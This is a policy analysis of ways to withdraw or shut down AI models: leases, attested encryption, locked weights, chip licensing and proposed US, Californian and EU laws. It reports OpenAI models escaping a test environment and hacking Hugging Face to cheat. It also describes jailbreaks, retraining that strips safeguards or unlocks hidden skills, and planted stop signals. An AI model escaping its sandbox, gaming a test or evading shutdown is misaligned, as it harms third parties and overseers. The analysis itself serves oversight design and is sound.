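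Licence terms have a similar limit. Meta prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them that way anyway, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). A licence gives the developer grounds to sue a company with an address and assets, which may be enough to make large firms comply.

Governments can restrict future releases. In July 2026, Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the United States was preparing to act against Chinese AI companies and that Beijing was apparently considering export controls on open-weight models. Such rules could reduce the number of new models that nobody can withdraw, but they can't delete copies people already have.

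Deleting every copy would also deprive defenders of a useful tool. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading hosted models, but their safeguards interfered because the analysis involved real attack commands. So it ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If honest users had been persuaded to delete that model because attackers could use it too, Hugging Face would have lost its copy while attackers kept theirs.

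Protecting likely targets helps against every copy, including stolen ones and those whose owners ignored the warning. If a model is good at finding flaws in a particular kind of software, the developer can report those flaws to the software's makers, who can fix them before an attacker uses the model to find them. But the developer has to know what the model is dangerous for, and some targets, such as people a fraudster might phone, are too numerous to protect one by one.

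Defenders may get some time to prepare. Uren cites a report in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most capable ones. If a hosted model shows a dangerous new ability in January, an open-weight model might have it by May. Software makers should fix what they can before then, because nobody will be able to withdraw the open-weight model once it is released.

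## Building a shut-off into an AI model before release

A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model has to prepare before releasing the first copy. It can reserve a legal right to revoke users' access, deliver the weights encrypted, or train limits into them. Some researchers would instead put the shut-off in the chips, so a regulator could stop the hardware regardless of the model it runs.

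### A legal right to restrict use remotely

Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, appeared in 2022. Its developers at first forbade recipients of the weights to pass them on without consent. They then switched to a more open licence, as Esser recorded in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, which let anyone copy, modify and share the weights if they avoided a list of harmful uses. In clause 7 of that licence, the developers reserved the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model" that broke its terms.

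Later licences in the same family kept this right, including the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), which covered later versions of Stable Diffusion, and the licence for the BigCode project's code-writing models. ScanCode LicenseDB, a collection of software licences, reproduces the BigCode clause in almost the same words. The Apache licence on the re-uploaded WizardLM-2 has no such clause.

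A downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion has no update channel, so nothing in it could enforce clause 7 of its licence. The Responsible AI Licenses explanation of the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* concedes that the restrictions alone "might not be enough" against misuse, and leaves the licensor to decide how to enforce them, depending on how people got the model. A licensor that hosts the model can close a user's account, but if the user has the file on a laptop, the licensor can only sue.

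The clause is still useful where a technical switch already exists, because a maker may need the owner's agreement before disabling anything. But it covers only people who break the licence. A clinic whose model misstates drug doses has not broken the licence, so the developer could not rely on the clause to contain the hazard. The original 2022 licence also reserved a right to update the model electronically, which might have covered such a case, but the November version dropped that right.

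The clause does little harm to honest users as long as nobody can carry it out. If a developer could, honest users would have reason to worry, because the clause sets no notice period and lets the licensor judge whether a breach occurred.

### Encrypted weights for approved machines

Remote attestation, a way for a chip to prove to a distant computer what software it is running, could stop an administrator from copying a licensed model's decrypted weights. The release would work like this:

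1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
2. When the customer's server starts, its hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint with a private key that the chip's maker installed at the factory.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved. If somebody has edited the program to skip the lease check, the fingerprint differs and no key is sent.
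4. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key in a form only that chip can read. The approved program decrypts the weights in protected memory that the administrator can't read.
5. The program renews its lease at intervals. If the lease runs out, it erases the key and the decrypted weights.

The main parts needed for a shut-off are already on sale. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, notes that modern GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, support remote attestation. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, markets this feature for confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from whoever operates the machine.

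This would stop a curious administrator and most dishonest customers, but it would also restrict honest ones. They would have to buy particular hardware, couldn't freely inspect or adapt the model, and would depend on both the developer's key server and the chip maker's signing system. A hospital with a support contract may find that acceptable, but a student with an ordinary laptop couldn't use the model at all.

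Attestation proves which program is running, but a bug in the approved program could still expose the weights on every server at once. Customers also have the machine in their own building, so they can spend as long as they like on a physical attack. One hardware-security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that researchers who got hold of hardware security modules, devices built to guard keys, had always managed to break their guarantees. That is one person's account of a different kind of device. But academics consulted for the paper said that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products before sale, so a developer shouldn't assume that protected memory will stay secure for years.

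### Leasing a model to 1,000 servers

Suppose a company leases an encrypted model to 1,000 customers, each with one server. At noon on a Monday, the company finds that the model misstates drug doses and stops renewing leases. At that moment, 960 servers are connected. The other 40 renewed their leases shortly before noon and then went offline, some for security reasons and some because their owners wanted to keep the model.

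With a seven-day lease renewed daily, the 960 connected servers stop by noon on Tuesday, and the last of the 40 stops by noon the following Monday. Applying the earlier lease calculation to other lengths gives these results:

| Lease and renewal | Connected servers stop within | Disconnected servers stop within | Outage a legitimate server is sure to survive | A copy extracted without the lease check |
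|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day, renewed hourly | 1 hour | 1 day | 23 hours | Keeps running |
| 7 days, renewed daily | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days | Keeps running |
| 30 days, renewed daily | 1 day | 30 days | 29 days | Keeps running |

A seven-day lease looks reasonable for a model that drafts letters. The company could phone the 40 missing customers on Monday afternoon, and a six-day allowance gives it time to repair its own servers. The 30-day lease is safer for customers who can't stay online, but it would leave a dangerous model running on their machines for up to a month.

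The outage figures hold only if a server can restart without fetching the key again. If the program keeps the key only in protected memory, a restart erases it. If 20 customers restarted their machines during a three-day failure of the key server, they would lose the model immediately, even though their leases were still valid. Storing the key on the customer's server, in a form only that server's hardware can read, would prevent this but give an attacker another place to look for the key.

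No lease affects weights that someone has extracted. If one of 1,000 customers extracts the weights and keeps them private, the company can still shut off the other 999 copies. If that customer publishes them and 10,000 people download them, the shut-off takes the model from 999 honest customers and leaves at least 10,000 copies outside the company's control.

Extraction also becomes more likely with every customer. Suppose each customer has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking the weights, through dishonesty or a break-in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 1 percent with ten customers and about 63 percent with 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000). A company that would regard one public copy as a disaster should lease the model to very few customers, or keep it hosted.

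### Models that need a key or obey a stop signal

A developer could also try to build the lock into the weights, which would remove the need for a key server or special hardware. The developer would train the model on examples that give good answers to prompts starting with a secret phrase, and poor answers or refusals to prompts without it. The finished model would perform well only for people who know the phrase.

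The phrase is a password shared by everyone who has that version of the model. If one customer posts it online, anyone can use it to unlock any copy, and the developer can't change the password in files it has already handed out. The phrase also never expires, so a customer who stops paying can keep using the model.

The ability also remains in the weights even when nobody types the phrase. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and other researchers built password-locked models to test how well evaluators could uncover hidden skills. They found that further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore a locked skill in full. Casper and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which modifying a model drew out harmful behaviour or abilities. A key-locked model can therefore keep casual users away from a function, but it won't stop somebody who can retrain it.

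A model can be trained to stop when it reads a certain signal, but the user controls what it reads and can keep it working by never sending the signal. Training it to refuse requests after a certain date fails for the same reason, because the model has no clock and relies on the date supplied by the surrounding program. The model also cannot reliably check that a signal is genuine, so it would probably respond to the right words whoever typed them. Someone who learned the signal could hide it in a web page and stop other people's models when their software reads that page.

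AI agents carry out tasks using other software, so an operator can cut off the resources an agent needs without changing the model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that does this. The operator can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the agent's credentials. This could work even when the agent runs on a local open-weight model, provided it needs the company's accounts to do harm. It does not stop a person from using a model to write a fraudulent letter.

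### Making weights hard to modify

Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers have tried two main ways to make this harder. Tamper-resistant training adjusts the weights so that later attempts to restore a harmful ability progress slowly. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

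Filtering the training data has produced some of the better results. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and other researchers removed text relevant to biological weapons from models' training data, in several stages that together used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million word fragments of biothreat-related text. Earlier defences applied after training had lasted less than a tenth as long. However, the models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a user with the right documents or a search tool could get round part of the protection.

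Other attempts at filtering have done worse. Casper and colleagues note that one team found it ineffective when applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effects of filtering seem to last when it removes a whole area of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. Details of the method may also matter, and developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

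Filtering hurts honest users too, because O'Brien's filter also discarded many harmless documents. The harm could be large in computer security, where attackers and defenders need overlapping knowledge. A filtered model would have been less useful to Hugging Face when the company had to analyse real attack commands.

Neither method gives the developer a shut-off. The limit applies to every copy from the first day, and the developer can't tighten it later if it finds another danger. The limit also isn't permanent. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the aim is to make the work "sufficiently onerous". The limit is still useful for open-weight models, because no other protection goes with the file when someone copies it to a machine the developer doesn't know about.

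### Chips that stop without a new licence

In 2024 the Center for New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would need a valid operating licence to run. Researchers call the idea offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update:

1. The chip starts and checks that its maker signed the firmware, with rollback protection to keep out versions that lack the licensing check.
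2. The chip looks in its memory for a licence, a small file signed by a regulator. The file names one chip, carries a licence number and gives an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace the chip's work.
3. The chip checks that the licence is meant for it, that the number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is genuine.
4. If it finds no valid licence, it reports this and refuses to compute.
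5. If it finds one, it records the number, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in about 7.7 days. The chip counts cycles and doesn't use the date, so an owner can't extend the licence by setting the clock back. The chips can also stay offline, because their owner can collect their identifying numbers, e-mail them to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

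However, an owner who had saved up ten licences could run a chip for 77 days after the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before sending more. The memory for recording used licences is also limited. A chip running continuously for five years would need about 237 licences of this size, while Petrie estimated that the suitable memory might have only tens or hundreds of bits free. Fewer, larger licences would fit, but a revoked chip would then run for longer.

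For approved owners, the main drawbacks are occasional paperwork and the loss of any unused allowance when a chip is switched off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder form in which a chip whose licence has expired keeps running at reduced capacity. This would be forced degradation rather than disablement, and could let a hospital finish urgent work while it renewed its licence.

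Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a robust version in about six months, and thought Nvidia's H100 chip already had most of the necessary security features. But chips already sold would get the firmware update only if their owners installed it, and anyone planning to misuse a chip would refuse. Petrie suggested making installation a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. Firmware is also vulnerable to physical attack, though an attacker might struggle to repeat one reliably on thousands of chips.

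A later design, proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), is meant to resist physical attacks by spreading thousands of small security blocks through each new chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as part of addition, and performs it only while it has an allowance left. To renew the allowance, the block produces a random number, the regulator signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks, not just one, without damaging the circuits beside them. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

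Petrie chose licences that expire over an "off" command because a command cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. Licences would last for days, so that owners could keep using their chips during a network failure. But each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip is switched on, so, as with the leased model, a restart during an outage would stop the chip until a new licence arrived. Losing every signing key would disable the chips permanently, and Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together.

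The 2025 design could be built only into new chips, and its stated aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips at a time. It isn't meant to catch one person with one graphics card. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) had also proposed adding controls to AI chips to support international agreements.

A chip lock of this kind also doesn't distinguish between models. If a regulator withheld licences from a university because one researcher was running a dangerous open-weight model, the university's climate simulations would stop too. Some milder proposals limit what owners can build. Under "fixed set" controls, a chip could communicate only with approved chips or only up to a maximum speed, which would make it harder to combine many chips into a supercomputer. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should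 Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) called this much narrower and less controversial than offline licensing. These controls would restrict training or running very large models but wouldn't affect smaller ones.

### The US Chip Security Act

The bill closest to putting controls of this sort into American law, the Chip Security Act, covers where chips are rather than whether they run. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act had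 not become law by 4 December.

A version that Huizenga offered in June, printed in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying that nobody has diverted them. Inspections or signed statements from a trusted company could be enough. Another method is for a trusted server to contact the chip and time the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second must have come from within about 150 kilometres. A slow reply proves much less, because an ordinary network delay can cause one.

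The bill includes a clause saying that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". The clause limits what the department must do under this one law. It doesn't forbid a chip maker to build a switch, or Congress to require one later, so CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, overstates the clause when it describes it as an explicit ban on kill switches.

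CAIS Action Fund also argues that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem. The June text protects that data less, since it would let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The Act could help create two things a remote switch would need, a record of chips abroad and a channel to reach them, but not a component that obeys a shutdown command. It also excludes chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, so it would have no effect on a model running on someone's laptop.

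The chip industry disagrees about whether location checks can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI chips must run its Fleet Intelligence tool. Faisal reports that the tool can track processors, so tracking chips in data centres is evidently practical, though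 smugglers will try to evade it.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

In 2025 China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of building kill switches and tracking into the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the accusation in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and argued that no chip should have them.

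Reber mainly argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile governments would try to control. Nvidia's chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic systems as well as AI data centres. Reber cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for officials. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users didn't trust it. Nvidia accepts optional software that the customer controls, such as a remote wipe, but compares a hardware switch to a car whose dealer "keeps a remote control for the parking brake". Some American car lenders do keep such a control, and it has endangered drivers, which supports Nvidia's argument.

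CNAS (2024) had already answered part of this in December 2024, when it placed the Clipper Chip at the bad end of a wide range of hardware mechanisms and Apple's Secure Enclave at the good end. The Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, ensures that only legitimate system software runs, which helps deter theft while protecting the owner's privacy. CAIS Action Fund adds that the Clipper Chip let officials read people's messages, while a location check reveals nothing about what a chip is computing. That is a good defence of the Chip Security Act, but not of offline licensing, which can stop the chip.

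Offline licensing avoids one of the dangers Reber describes. An intruder who steals the regulator's signing key can issue licences that keep forbidden chips running, but can't send a command that stops everyone else's. To shut down a country's data centres, an attacker would have to prevent licences from being issued or delivered until the chips' allowances ran out, which would give the owners days to respond. A pushed command, like the one used in the attack on Viasat's modems, would give them no time to respond.

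Reber's objection is more persuasive about dependence. Under offline licensing, a chip needs repeated approval from whoever holds the keys to keep working, including during a war or a trade dispute. A foreign buyer might trust the technology but not trust the US government to keep issuing licences. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that linking American chips with built-in enforcement gives competitors room to offer alternatives. If buyers moved to chips without licensing, regulators would lose this control altogether. Limiting the requirement to large data centres, and so excluding scanners and radar, would answer the objection about medical and safety equipment but not the one about foreign buyers' dependence on the US government.

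### Which shut-offs work on which copies

The options apply differently to the four groups of local copies. The two rows on chips describe proposals, and the other rows describe methods a developer could use now.

| Option | Vendor-managed | Licensed and encrypted | Open-weight | Stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence clause on remote restriction | Supports an update the vendor can already send | Supports a refusal to renew | Grounds to sue a user the developer can identify | No use, since the thief agreed to nothing |
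| Attested hardware with a lease | Possible, but ordinary updates are usually enough | Stops every copy within the lease, except extracted ones | Can't apply to weights that are already public | Stops a thief who took only the encrypted file |
| Secret key or stop signal in the weights | Adds little to an update | Deters casual misuse | Fails once somebody leaks the key, withholds the signal or retrains the model | Fails in the same way |
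| Filtered data or tamper-resistant training | Limits every copy from the start | Limits every copy from the start | Slows misuse, and is often the only protection left | Slows misuse |
| Offline licensing of chips | No effect on phones under data-centre schemes | Stops the whole server, not just the model | Stops copies on licensed chips, but not on laptops | Stops the copy only if the thief uses licensed chips |
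| Location checks under the Chip Security Act | None | None | None | May reveal smuggled chips, but not the copy |

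## Deciding who may order an AI model disabled

Even when a developer can switch off a model, someone else may make the decision. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to stop providing two of them to foreigners. In response, Anthropic shut both down worldwide for 18 days.

### The June 2026 order

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It covered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

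The order followed a complaint from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power but also competes with it. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could help someone get a cyber weapon working, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and revealed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. In late July it was still unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim.

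In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to restrict what customers could do with its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. These events don't prove that the government was retaliating, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which made it hard for the company to respond and for anyone else to rule out a political motive.

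The government relied on export control law, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. Rozenshtein wrote that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is doubtful that a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server has received an export, because the software stays there. In January the House had passed a bill that would extend export controls to this kind of remote access, presumably because members doubted that existing law covered it.

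Anthropic could comply within hours because it controlled the servers the models ran on. If it had published the weights in May, the same letter could have made it stop offering downloads, but copies already on people's computers would have kept running. Rozenshtein noted that export law fits weights better than access to a hosted model, since the weights are the technology itself. The government therefore has clearer legal authority over weights than over hosted models, even though an order can't stop copies that have already been released.

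### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give the government a power specifically for ordering AI models disabled. According to the press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the new power, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA.

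The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product built on one, and offer it to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". A company and its affiliates must also have earned a combined total of at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

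The revenue test could leave out the newest models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so on a literal reading its developer would owe no duties for it until January 2028 at the earliest. A regulator could avoid this by treating successive versions of a model as one technology, but the bill doesn't specify whether it may.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off all its users or just one account, and shut it down completely. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

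- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

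Only the second item requires any actual harm. The last is very broad, because a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program could count as pursuing an unintended goal. The Secretary would have a lot of discretion to decide whether an incident had happened, but could only order action proportionate to it.

The bill does not count incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that this is awkward, because the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an agent has left that environment once it is on another company's servers.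 The government would still have trouble showing that the bill covers a model nobody outside OpenAI could use.

The Anthropic case fits no better. Neither side's account of the jailbreak mentions any deaths or large losses, and a model that answers a forbidden question because a user tricked it isn't obviously pursuing a goal of its own. The press release presents the bill as a response to both incidents, but the Secretary might not have been able to use it in either.

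### Orders, penalties and appeals

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had done so. The department would check compliance by inspection or audit and report to Congress.

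In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider graded measures, including slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving people who depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill only requires the Secretary to consider the graded measures, so the final rules could leave them out.

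If the Secretary orders a company at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 to shut down a model, the company has until noon on Wednesday, 48 hours later, to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is refused. The model stays off meanwhile, because asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., until 30 April. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order.

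Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. A company that kept its model running for 18 days, the length of time Anthropic's models were off, could owe $360 million. For the smallest company the bill covers, that would be 72 percent of a year's revenue from the technology. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day, but a company that corrected a minor one within 30 days would pay nothing.

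Only the company can use the bill's appeal procedure. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June order on 23 June and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. Under the bill, a customer like Legion would be entitled to notice, if practicable, but could not ask the Secretary to reconsider. Customers could be left out of the decision, as EchoStar's subscribers were in the TiVo case. A simple improvement would be to let affected customers file a joint petition that the Secretary must address in writing.

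The bill, H.R. 9917, is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January, but that seems unlikely. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that in September senators expected no movement on a kill-switch bill planned by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, noted that any AI law would also have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

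*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three rival bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

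### Published weights under the bill

A developer that only publishes weights for download probably falls outside the AI Kill Switch Act. It doesn't host the model, and it would rarely earn $500 million from a free file. A court would have to read "other similar mechanism" very broadly to include a download page.

The bill is less clear about a developer that earns, say, $1 billion a year from hosting a model and also publishes its weights. It would require the developer to be able to stop the "covered technology" from running. Read literally, that could include copies on other people's laptops, which the developer can't stop. The sponsors probably meant only the hosted service, but they did not write that limit into the bill.

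The Secretary could settle the question. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, the department would have to update the definitions of who and what the bill covers, weighing factors that include "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The bill doesn't indicate which way this factor should count. Because nobody can switch off published weights, one Secretary might exempt them and another might include them. Including them would in practice ban companies from openly releasing the largest models, since no publisher could comply. Congress should make a decision that important itself.

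As written, the bill could reach some copies of open-weight models through the companies that host them. A cloud provider that earned $500 million from serving one large model would be operating a covered system, so the Secretary could order it to stop. This power would matter mainly for the largest models, since those that fit on a laptop usually cost far less than $100 million to train.

### California's changing position

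SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), this covered the training of the model, the model itself, and all modified or unmodified copies "controlled by a developer". The committee added that the models people download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The bill therefore avoided the uncertainty in Lieu and Moran's text but did nothing about downloaded copies.

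It also gave a court the power to order a shutdown. The state's attorney general could have asked for one, or for an order to delete the model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A court order would have been slower than one from a cabinet secretary, but in most cases the court would have heard from the developer first.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for a different approach. Their June 2025 report did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. SB 53, which Newsom signed later that year, was also milder than SB 1047. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose their plans for shutting down models under their control, but not to maintain the ability to shut them down, according to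 an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Newsom reopened the question after AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. An executive order in September asked experts to consider a shutoff, and their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that companies develop independently verified plans for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, as well as a power to limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

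Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act has no similar condition. Such a condition is useful because a company willing to fix a fault usually knows better than an official which part of its service to stop.

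The panel also wants developers of large systems to show that they can shut down models in an emergency. A developer could easily show this for models on its own servers, but not for weights it has published. Legislators who turn the recommendation into a bill will have to choose between a limit like the one in SB 1047 and a rule that effectively forbids open release. They can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

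### Recall under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can seek to have an AI model recalled, and Article 3 defines the recall of a system to include disabling its use. Article 20 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to act without waiting for an order. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the firms that distribute or use it.

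These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a provider should check which date applies to its product.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

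It is unclear what recalling a published model would involve, because Article 3 of the Act defines recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products. That definition covers any measure that aims to take a system out of service or disable it, whether or not the measure succeeds. If the Commission applied it to models, a developer could comply by taking down its own download page, asking websites and hosts to remove their copies, and warning users. If the Commission insisted on results, no developer of a popular open-weight model could comply, and the fine would in effect punish the developer for the original release.

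The Act's preamble acknowledges that its requirements may be harder to enforce once a model is released under an open-source licence. The developer of a model powerful enough to pose a systemic risk must therefore notify the Commission early, which gives officials a chance to raise concerns before release. Özcan and colleagues argue that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can remove.

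### The dispute over who holds the switch

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act point out that, when it was introduced, no federal law required developers to be able to stop their own models. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported such a requirement. The institute campaigns for AI regulation. Voters who want companies to have an off switch may also not want the Homeland Security Secretary to control it, so the poll is weaker evidence of support for that part of the bill.

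What happened in June gives the sponsors a better argument. The government shut down two models without a law written for the purpose, so refusing to pass one would not stop officials from disabling models. A law could at least require them to identify an incident, choose a proportionate measure and answer to a court. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

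Critics doubt that the proposed laws would provide that protection. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warned that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. An official who could turn off the main AI service used by newspapers, law firms or opposition parties could also threaten to do so, and a company might give in without outsiders knowing.

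Rasser wants the government to bear the burden of proof. An independent agency would assess an urgent claim within 72 hours and could impose a temporary restriction, which would end unless the agency then published a written finding within 30 days. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, an order stays in force if the Secretary does not answer a petition within five days. Rasser's version is better for any long restriction, because an agency that can't explain in a month why a model is dangerous probably lacks the evidence. However, a slow or underfunded agency might let a justified order lapse. Rasser would protect the agency's funding to guard against this, and give its leaders fixed terms to guard against political pressure.

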